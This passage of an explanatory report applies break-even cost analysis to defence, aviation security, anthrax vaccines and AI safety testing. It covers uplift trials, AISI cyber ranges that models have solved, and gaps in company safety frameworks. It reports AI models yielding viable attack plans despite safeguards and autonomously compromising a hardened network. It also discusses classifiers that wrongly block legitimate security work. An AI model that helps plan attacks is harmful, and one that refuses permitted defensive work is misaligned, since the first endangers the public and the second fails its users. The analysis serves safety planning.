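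Planners can justify the cost of a specialised capability by estimating the loss it would prevent in a threat scenario, or by working out how likely that scenario must be for the spending to pay off. They can also point to its uses in other scenarios, or show that nobody could build it in time after a warning.

### How likely the event has to be

Suppose a specialised programme costs $5 million a year and would cut the loss from a $10 billion event by 20 per cent, or $2 billion. If the event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the programme prevents an average of $20 million in losses a year, four times its cost.

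Planners seldom know the chance of a rare event. Break-even analysis asks instead how high the chance would have to be:

break-even chance per year = annual cost ÷ (loss from the event × share of the loss prevented)

This programme breaks even if the event has a 0.25 per cent chance of happening each year ($5 million divided by $2 billion), equivalent to once in 400 years. Planners who think the event is more likely than that have a reason to pay for the programme.

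The programme's benefit includes only the losses it prevents beyond those already prevented by shared measures such as monitoring. If shared measures already halve the loss to $5 billion, the programme prevents 20 per cent of that, or $1 billion, and the break-even chance doubles to 0.5 per cent.

Planners who ignore this count some benefits twice. The programme alone would prevent $2 billion of loss and the shared measures alone $5 billion, but together they would prevent $6 billion, not $7 billion. RAND's *Choosing Defense Project Portfolios* describes a method for choosing a set of projects that allows for such overlaps. Measures can also depend on each other. Chemistry reviewers can't prevent anything if they never receive an alert, so planners should evaluate them together with the monitoring that alerts them.

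The chance of a scenario should also be estimated as if the programme did not exist. Davis points out that some wars are unlikely because the United States can fight them. Cutting the capability because such a war looks unlikely could make it more likely.

### Three ways to stop a hijacking

*Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) applied break-even analysis to three American measures against a repeat of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

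| Measure | Cost per year | Break-even rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A second barrier to protect the cockpit while its door is open | $13.5 million | One in 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | One in 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | More than two a year |

The rates refer to attacks that would succeed without the measure. Stewart and Mueller assumed that the other layers of security, such as locked cockpit doors and passengers who fight back, were already in place. They suggested fitting the barriers to every airliner, doubling the budget for armed pilots and cutting the air marshals' budget by three-quarters. They estimated that this would save more than $800 million a year with little or no loss of security.

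They acknowledge that their model covers one scenario and treats the layers as independent. An air marshal might also stop somebody from setting off a bomb, which a cockpit barrier can't do, so the comparison may undervalue the marshals. Marshals would still need a great many other uses to justify a cost of $1.2 billion.

### Other uses and time to build

Every other use of a specialised capability lowers its break-even chance. If the $5 million programme also prevented $1 million a year of ordinary losses, protection against the rare event would have to justify only the remaining $4 million. With shared measures in place, the break-even chance would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent.

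Planners then have to decide which budget should fund the capability. *Portfolio-Analysis Methods for Assessing Capability Options*, a 2008 RAND study, looked at ways to strike distant targets at short notice. It found that the case for a new bomber or satellite depended heavily on how much of the cost planners charged to that one mission. If the military would buy the bomber anyway, planners should perhaps charge the mission only for the extra aircraft it needs. But if the planners for each mission assume that the money for the bomber will come from another mission's budget, it can look inexpensive to all of them and still go unfunded.

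The time needed to build a capability can justify paying for it early. Between 1979 and 1981, American officials began preparing forces for the Persian Gulf, where the United States had almost none. They paid for transport, a new headquarters and better airfields on the island of Diego Garcia. Davis traces the capabilities used in the 1991 Gulf War directly to those decisions. Officials made no formal comparison of costs and benefits. Davis thinks such a comparison would have let opponents claim that diverting two or three divisions would lose a war in Europe.

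This is a good example of preparation proving useful, but people are more likely to remember such cases than the preparations nobody used. Long lead times also don't require planners to buy the full amount. Under Tagarev and Ivanova's rule, for instance, planners keep enough that they can build the rest within the warning time.

### Davis's scorecard

Planners also have to choose between programmes that all seem worthwhile. Davis's scorecard lists the options in rows and the reasons for wanting them in columns. Scores run from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good), and the existing force gets 5 in every column. These are four of the six options in Davis's example, which uses invented scores and costs:

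| Option | Conflict type A | Conflict type B | Managing the force | Reassuring allies, deterring enemies | Weighted total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weight* | *1/3* | *1/6* | *1/4* | *1/4* | | |
| Small smart bombs | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6.2 | $50 million |
| Standing joint headquarters | 7 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | $250 million |
| Support for independent brigades | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.1 | $300 million |
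| Extra squadron of F-22 fighters | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6.2 | $600 million |

Davis divides each total by the cost, which puts the options in the order shown. The fighters score the same as the bombs but cost twelve times as much.

A weighted total makes it very difficult for a specialised capability to win. An option that raised the score for type B conflicts from 5 to a perfect 10 and changed nothing else would add only 0.8 to the total, because that column has a weight of one-sixth. The headquarters adds 1.8 by gaining two or three points in each of three columns.

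Nobody can set the weights objectively, so Davis doesn't treat the total as the answer. Davis recommends that planners redo the table from about three respectable points of view, such as those of someone worried about being ready now and someone worried about a major war much later, and look for options that rank high in every version. Davis expects the bombs and the headquarters to pass this test, and thinks that passing can make it embarrassing not to fund such options, even for people who prefer others.

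RAND's 2008 version leaves the total out of its main table and colours each cell from red to green. The columns show an easier and a harder version of each of three missions, plus the overall risk. In its example, existing forces rate very poor against targets that soon disappear, and a fast conventional missile solves the problem. An average could have hidden both the weakness and the missile's value. Officials can open a cell to see the reasons for its colour and change the assumptions (Davis, Shaver and Beck, 2008, *Improving Strategic Planning at the Department of Defense*).

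Separate charts add up the scores under each of four sets of priorities. When planners count only the easier cases, spending more keeps improving the results. When they ignore one of the three missions, the advanced bomber is no longer worth its cost. Officials can therefore see which judgement they would have to accept to buy the bomber.

### A vaccine for 25 million people

In March 2004 the US government announced plans to buy up to 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, enough for 25 million people, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS to buy up to 75 million doses of new anthrax vaccine* (2004). California Healthline's *Federal Government To Purchase 75 Million Doses of Experimental Anthrax Vaccine* reported that the government was planning for a "broad assault" on American cities. The stock would cover everyone in the New York and Washington areas, or in other cities that terrorists might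 attack.

The health department, HHS, gave VaxGen an $877.5 million contract, or about $35 for each person covered. VaxGen had three years to deliver, but the government cancelled the contract. The Federation of American Scientists put the company's own spending at about $175 million and said this was the risk that had kept large drug companies from bidding.

The government also bought an older vaccine, agreeing in 2011 to pay up to $1.25 billion for 44.75 million doses over five years (Powers, 2011, *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract*). That is about $28 a dose, compared with less than $12 under the cancelled contract.

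Critics objected to several parts of the programme:

- GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, warned that more than $100 million worth of the older vaccine could expire each year from 2008.
- Rempfer, in *The Anthrax Vaccine*, listed past problems with that vaccine's safety and effectiveness, and suggested using antibiotics and developing a new vaccine.
- A *New York Times* investigation found that anthrax vaccine had taken about half of the national stockpile's annual budget of half a billion dollars, leaving less for supplies that the country needed against COVID-19, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation*.

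The last criticism relies partly on hindsight. An anthrax attack in 2020 would have made the same budget look wise, and nobody can make millions of doses in the days after an attack. But a pandemic was already one of the government's planning scenarios, and protective supplies are useful in many kinds of outbreak.

Antibiotics affect the calculation even more. CIDRAP News' *Anthrax countermeasures better than in 2001, but work remains* reported that the stockpile held enough antibiotics to treat 60 million people for 60 days. The response plan adds vaccine to protect people from spores that become active later. The vaccine's estimated benefit should therefore count only the deaths it would prevent that antibiotics would not.

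Suppose the vaccine costs $100 million a year to replace, and planners value each life saved at $10 million. It breaks even at a 1 per cent yearly chance of attack if it would save 1,000 people whom antibiotics would not, and at a 10 per cent chance if it would save only 100. The last few million doses are even harder to justify, because they would matter only in an attack on several large cities.

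### What specialised AI tests cost

AI developers and evaluators publish much more about the size of their tests than about their cost. The table describes some published tests and what it would take to repeat each kind on a new model.

| Test | Published scale | What a repeat needs |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | 153 beginners, eight weeks | New participants, a laboratory, materials |
| Computer-based biology trial | 57 beginners, up to two months | New participants |
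| Red team | An average of about 50 hours for each full success in Anthropic's public challenge | More of the testers' time |
| Cyber range | A 32-step attack in one example | Computing time, until models master the range |

A cyber range may be expensive to build, but the developer can spread that cost over every model it tests. Human trials need new participants each time.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some idea of the expense. Its 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 paid hours. At an assumed $25 an hour, wages would be nearly $570,000, before bonuses, staff, equipment and materials.

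Even this trial was too small. Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19 per cent of people without AI and 40 per cent of people with it would finish the central tasks, but only about 6 per cent of all participants did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take roughly 630 people, about four times as many as took part.

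Asking experts is far cheaper than running a trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 specialists and skilled forecasters about the trial. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The trial left AI's effect uncertain, but beginners found the work much harder than the forecasters expected, with or without AI.

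A slow test also becomes less useful while it runs. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight-week trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. METR (2026) notes that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

Developers could use a few expensive trials to choose cheaper tests. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) describes a proposal to record in detail how participants use a model, then match their successes and failures to benchmark tasks that developers could repeat on every new model. Choosing materials is an obvious candidate for such a task, since models in the laboratory trial often gave wrong answers when participants needed help with it. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so beginners may not improve as much as a model's test scores do.

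### Running the cheap tests first

NIST's staged approach can save a developer a lot of money because it starts with cheap tests and moves to costly ones only if the results are unclear or worrying.

Suppose a company releases ten models a year, a cheap test costs $20,000 and a laboratory trial costs $1 million. Giving every model a laboratory trial would cost $10 million. If the company instead gives every model the cheap test, and only three get unclear or worrying results and go on to a laboratory trial, the total is $3.2 million.

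The saving comes with a risk that a dangerous model passes the cheap test. Break-even analysis can help the company decide whether to run the trial anyway. If the trial would let the company prevent $500 million of harm from such a model, spending $1 million on it is worthwhile when the chance that the cheap test missed the danger exceeds one in 500.

Using cheap tests to decide which models need expensive ones saves nothing once every model gets a worrying result. By early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A test like that can no longer rule out concern about a leading model. A high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either, and NIST warns that more realistic tests may not confirm what a cheap benchmark suggests.

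The developer can then pay for the trial, or add the safeguards without waiting for certainty, as Anthropic did in May 2025. An expensive trial makes sense only if its result could change the decision and it would cost less than unnecessary safeguards.

### When safeguards block legitimate users

Safeguards also hinder people who mean no harm. Anthropic acknowledges that the wide safety margin on Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers may cause them to block even debugging, log analysis and responses to an attack in progress.

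The description of the classifiers gives no rate of mistaken blocks, so these figures are invented. Suppose legitimate users send a million security requests a week, the classifier wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them, and each mistaken block wastes $10 of somebody's time. Those blocks would cost $5.2 million a year. If the $5 million programme were this classifier, they would raise its cost to $10.2 million and its break-even chance from 0.5 to about 1 per cent.

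Now suppose the company widens its safety margin and wrongly blocks 3 per cent, which adds $10.4 million a year in wasted time. If the event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the wider margin breaks even only if it prevents another $1 billion of loss from the event, as much as the whole classifier prevented before. A classifier can be worthwhile overall and still be too cautious, so a developer should justify each widening of the margin separately.

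Ten dollars is also too low a figure when the blocked user is trying to stop an attack. If blocking defenders leaves flaws unfixed, attackers will exploit some of them, which cancels part of the classifier's benefit. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers from responsible reports of flaws.

### Weak probabilities and enormous losses

Break-even analysis is most useful when the break-even point is extreme. People don't need a precise forecast to doubt that there would be more than two otherwise successful hijackings a year. But if informed people's estimates of the chance of an unprecedented AI-assisted attack range from 0.01 to 5 per cent, calculating a break-even chance of 0.5 per cent can't settle their disagreement.

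Planners can still improve the other figures. A red team can test whether a classifier prevents 20 per cent of the remaining loss. If it prevents only 5 per cent, the break-even chance rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent. Planners also need to ask how many attackers would switch to another method. Stewart and Mueller cite research that found Islamist militants in Spain and Britain to be poor planners and slow to learn, but switching to a different AI model takes very little skill.

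Very large losses create the opposite problem, because almost any programme then seems worth buying. If the event would cost $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, the $5 million programme breaks even if the event is expected only once in 20,000 years. A nearly useless programme that prevented only a thousandth of the remaining loss would still break even if the event had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year.

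The best reply is that a programme shouldn't win funding just because it would break even. If a hundred programmes pass that test and the budget covers ten, planners have to compare how much loss each would prevent for the same money. They should also require evidence that a programme works, because even a huge potential loss doesn't justify funding a programme whose benefit is only assumed.

The Cato Institute argues that American counterterrorism decisions are exceptionally risk-averse, partly because officials fear the reaction if they relax a measure that isn't cost-effective. Stewart and Mueller note that governments normally base decisions on average losses because they can absorb large ones. That rule is reasonable for a hijacking, but less so for a catastrophe a country might not recover from. Paying more than the average loss to prevent such a catastrophe can be sensible.

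Developers also don't bear all the harm their models might cause. Suppose lawsuits and lost customers would cost a company a tenth of the loss from an attack. With shared measures in place, the $5 million programme would save the company only $100 million per attack, so the chance of an attack would have to be 5 per cent, instead of 0.5 per cent, for the company to break even. If the chance is between those figures, the programme is worth buying for society but not for the company.

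Sharing the cost closes some of this gap. If five companies split the cost of a $5 million test that each would otherwise run alone, the break-even chance for each falls from 5 to 1 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio jointly funded Hong and colleagues' trial, and SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that the organisation has begun licensing its tests to several developers. Companies can't share the cost of safeguards as easily, because each has to run them on its own service and deal with its own blocked customers. Governments may have to require spending on safeguards or make developers liable for more of the harm.

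## Checking whether the scenarios still cover the threat

A developer can choose its tests and safeguards sensibly and still be unprepared if its scenarios no longer match the threat. The scenarios may omit an attack, or they may set a parameter too low, giving the attacker less skill, money or access to AI than real attackers have. A scenario may also be accurate but its test saturated, meaning that every new model passes and the developer can no longer tell from the results which one is more dangerous.

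Planners have to check separately for missing scenarios and for tests that don't distinguish between models. Making a hacking test harder won't help them notice that nobody has written a bombing scenario, and adding a scenario is of little use if all models score about the same on its test.

### Attacks that nobody included

GAO investigators used four leading AI models to get feasible plans for conventional attacks, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The companies say they have improved their safeguards since the test.

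Company safety frameworks mostly leave such attacks out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined twelve frameworks and found that nine cover two to four kinds of risk. The usual ones are cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Most companies don't explain why they chose these risks and excluded others.

OpenAI and Meta publish their criteria for including a risk. It has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (beyond what people could already do), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A conventional attack could fail the "net new" criterion, because people planned bombings long before AI. It could also fail the severity criterion, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

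These are fair reasons to give conventional attacks a lower priority, but planners still need to estimate the harm they could cause. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of a bombing that kills 50 people by 10 percentage points, and the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 by 0.01 percentage points. On average, AI then adds five deaths a year through bombings and one through biological attacks. A government might still spend more on preventing the biological attack because it would be much harder to recover from. But to make that choice knowingly, the government needs both attacks in its set of scenarios.

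An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional threats as about equal in importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire terrorism experts. War on the Rocks (2026) suggests that conventional threats are neglected because national security specialists tend to think first about rival states, and because AI companies, which see the government as both a customer and a regulator, have reasons to stress the same concerns.

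A company can refuse requests about bombs under its ordinary rules even if its framework doesn't mention bombs, but it may never evaluate whether its models are capable of helping with an attack that isn't in the framework.

### How outsiders rate the companies' scenarios

SaferAI evaluated the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

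Several of the criteria concern how companies write their scenarios and keep them current:

| What the company should commit to | Highest scores | The others |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for kinds of risk nobody has identified | None above 10% | 0–10% |
| Modelling how a risk could turn into harm | Meta 41%, xAI 31% | 4–29% |
| Tracking changes outside the model, such as attackers' abilities | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | 0–10% |
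| Retesting models on a regular schedule | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven at 10% or less |
| Adding newly found risks to its risk models | Meta 75% | Ten at 10% or less |

The first row concerns missing scenarios, and hardly any company promises to look for them. The third row concerns outdated parameters. Ten of the twelve companies track what their models can do but pay little or no attention to whether attackers have become more skilled or whether it has become cheaper to get dangerous help from a model. None of them publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models, so outsiders can't tell which scenarios a company considers most important.

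The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company can score badly despite good private threat modelling, or score well while breaking its promises. The ratings also depend on the criteria. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, while SaferAI gave them 21 and 20 per cent. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that SaferAI assessed.

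Even so, harsh marking probably doesn't explain the near-zero scores for finding unknown risks, because the evaluators found no company that described a process for finding them.

### Attackers who are stronger than the scenario assumes

A scenario can describe the right attack and still go out of date as attackers gain better tools. In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

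The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had to revise its own assumptions quickly. It measures the length of cyber tasks that AI models can reliably complete, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat its projections again, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

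Over a year, the tasks that models can complete become 2.8 times as long if the doubling time is eight months, and 5.9 times as long if it is 4.7 months. A planner who used the November figure to describe attackers a year later would have assumed less than half the ability that the February figure implies.

Attackers' access to capable models can also change. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber ability. It later found a narrower gap, but cautioned that open models might not match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A scenario that assumes dangerous abilities exist only on hosted services may therefore stay accurate for less than a year.

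Planners could catch such changes by recording the evidence behind each parameter and what would make them revise it. If the price of running a model falls, they should revise the number of tries they assume an attacker can make. If a scenario assumes that the attacker can't get a model with some ability, they should revise it when an open-weight model first shows that ability. Planners can do this with little work and without reopening the debate about which scenarios to include.

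### Tests that every new model passes

AISI's cyber ranges show how quickly a test can stop being informative. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, where the designers planted a weak route for models to find. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The range was still informative at that point because even models that failed to finish got different scores.

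The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no planted route. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised it in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

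| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and the institute's chief executive said they had expected it to last a lot longer.

Several of the test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automated protection but no security team to watch for intruders and respond. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this could hinder an attacker by leaving fewer ways in, or help by leaving less to search.

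Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI also misconfigured the range's network, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first compromising the machines on the outside. They still had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would. The result is good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

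The lack of internet access probably also limited the models, and AISI thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test can't replace an uplift trial.

Even with these limits, the result undermines some scenario parameters. The models received only a goal and worked out the attack themselves, doing original security research along the way. SaferAI left out amateur attacks on critical infrastructure because amateurs generally lack the skill, but an attacker who only has to state a goal may not need that skill. Zero Energy simulated an office network without industrial controls or defenders, so the result can't show that amateurs could now sabotage a power station. It is still a good reason to put the scenario back and test it.

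The range is already nearly too easy to be useful for comparing models. Both Astra models have a perfect record, and even twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. The two models still differ in time and cost. Someone with $1,000 to spend on computing could pay for five typical runs with GPT-6.2 Astra but only two with GPT-6 Astra. But if a future model solved the range for $20, planners couldn't tell from Zero Energy whether it was only cheaper or could also defeat much stronger defences.

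Models can also exceed the highest threshold a company has set. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. AISI considers that its results support this rating for both Astra models. Critical is the top level of OpenAI's scale, so the company will need some other measure to decide whether a later model calls for stronger safeguards.

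Tests with several levels of difficulty last longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two of the models that AISI tested:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

On Zero Energy, one of the same two models scored zero and the other got a full score. Irregular's results show how large the improvement was, and the unsolved elite challenges leave room to measure further progress. The difficulty labels are not perfect, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. Irregular's simplest suite also has little room left to measure improvement, because GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of its 22 challenges at least once.

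Evaluators need to start building a replacement for a test before models saturate it. Cybench is already saturated. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would roughly double in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. A range that looked twice as hard as necessary when work began would be only just hard enough when it opened.

### Finding what the set omits

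NIST recommends monitoring for misuse after release, which can reveal a new kind of attacker or an unexpected attack route. The scenarios will cover these only if the developer adds them to its threat profiles. Monitoring works much less well for attacks that have not begun, and hardly at all for open-weight models.

Exploratory threat modelling looks for scenarios before anyone attempts them. Meta's framework describes periodic exercises and workshops for this, and Meta promises to design new tests for any threats they find. SaferAI's evaluators gave Meta the highest score for this process but criticised it for starting only if a model could enable an entire attack. The process may therefore miss a model that helps with only the hardest half.

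*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that current AI risk analysis is limited mainly by its failure to list possible catastrophes. It proposes writing imaginative scenarios and estimating their likelihood and damage, much as insurers do for events that have never happened. In its biological example, few people both know how to make a weapon and want to use one, but AI could give those who want to use one the skills to make it.

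Planners can list groups that want to cause harm, write down the skill each one lacks, and check after every major release whether a model now supplies it. The list would include amateurs who want to attack critical infrastructure from the start, even if planners judged such an attack impossible. This method depends on knowing who wants to cause harm. It can also produce far more scenarios than anyone could test, so planners would still have to estimate which ones matter.

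Another approach is to make predictions that events can prove wrong. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Harvard's Belfer Center, 2026), Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues imagine that such an attack has happened and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have led to it. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

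A set of scenarios alone can't be wrong in this sense, because it doesn't predict that the attacks will happen. The predictions can be wrong, and if the first attack came by a route they ruled out, planners would know which assumption to change. But planners would learn this only after a catastrophe, and one attack is little evidence about the next. The predictions also cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so even a very deadly bombing planned with AI would not test them.

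Predictions about smaller and more frequent events would be more useful for routine checks. A developer could forecast how many of the next 50 accounts it bans for fraud will belong to organised groups, or whether any open-weight model will finish a particular cyber range within six months. AISI made an informal forecast of this kind when it expected Zero Energy to last. The forecast was wrong, which gave the institute a clear reason to revise its assumptions.

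Planners also need information that no single organisation has. Developers can see how people try to misuse their models, while intelligence agencies know more about what hostile groups are trying to acquire. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center to combine government and industry information. Hersman's main example is the June dispute over Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which the government and Anthropic improvised the rules because they had no shared facts. Three American research institutes have proposed similar ways to share information about AI threats.

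Hersman expects the problem to be worse for biology. Companies and governments already have ways to share information about cyber attacks, but they have no comparable channels for biological threats, where much of the intelligence is highly classified.

A fusion center seems well suited to correcting parameters, such as how much money a group has or which models it uses, but it may be less good at finding missing scenarios. If national security specialists concentrate on rival states, as War on the Rocks suggests, a center staffed by them could overlook the same attacks that the company frameworks omit. Including police officers and terrorism researchers would help with this. Secrecy would also make the center's scenarios hard for outsiders to check, though publishing a summary of each change could reduce that problem.

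### Revising the set without losing the comparison

Revising AI scenarios and tests makes progress hard to measure, as revising the National Planning Scenarios would have. AISI describes the Zero Energy test as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say how much harder, so nobody can use the two results to calculate how much models improved between April and December.

Suppose a company counts how many of its 20 scenarios its safeguards can handle, then replaces them with 20 harder ones and improves its safeguards in the same year. The old and new counts aren't directly comparable, because both the scenarios and the safeguards have changed. Developers can keep results comparable by running the old and new scenarios side by side for a while.

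| | Old scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's safeguards | 12 | 8 |
| This year's safeguards | 16 | 12 |

If the company tested only each year's safeguards on that year's scenarios, it would report 12 out of 20 both years and appear to have made no progress. Testing this year's safeguards on both sets shows that they handle four more of the old scenarios than last year's did, and that the new set is harder by about four scenarios. Testing last year's safeguards on the new scenarios takes more work, but shows whether the improvement carries over to threats the company wasn't preparing for when it made the changes.

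This works only if the old test still separates strong results from weak ones. If two models always finish both of AISI's ranges, evaluators can't use their results to compare how hard the ranges are. Weaker models that fail partway through each range would be more informative, so evaluators should run them on a new range even though nobody is worried about them. AISI could also rerun the Astra models on the corrected version of Zero Energy to find out how much the setup error helped them.

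Old scenarios become less useful for comparison if developers tune their safeguards to them. A company that has spent a year fixing failures on the same 20 scenarios may handle all of them and still do badly on a slightly different attack. Keeping some scenarios secret from developers would reduce this problem.

Different parts of the set also need different review schedules. Prices and the abilities of open-weight models can change with any release, so planners should check those parameters every few months. The list of scenarios can probably wait for a yearly review, unless an incident reveals an attack that nobody had included. In its framework, Naver promises to retest its models every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

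Frequent revision also gives a company more chances to lower its standards unnoticed. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cyber attacks. The final version, published in August 2025, omitted these thresholds. There may have been good reasons for the change, but SaferAI's evaluators point out that outsiders can't distinguish a sensible update from a weaker commitment unless companies publish what they changed and why. A useful record would include the old and new value of each parameter, the evidence for the change, and the results the latest model would have received under the old rules.
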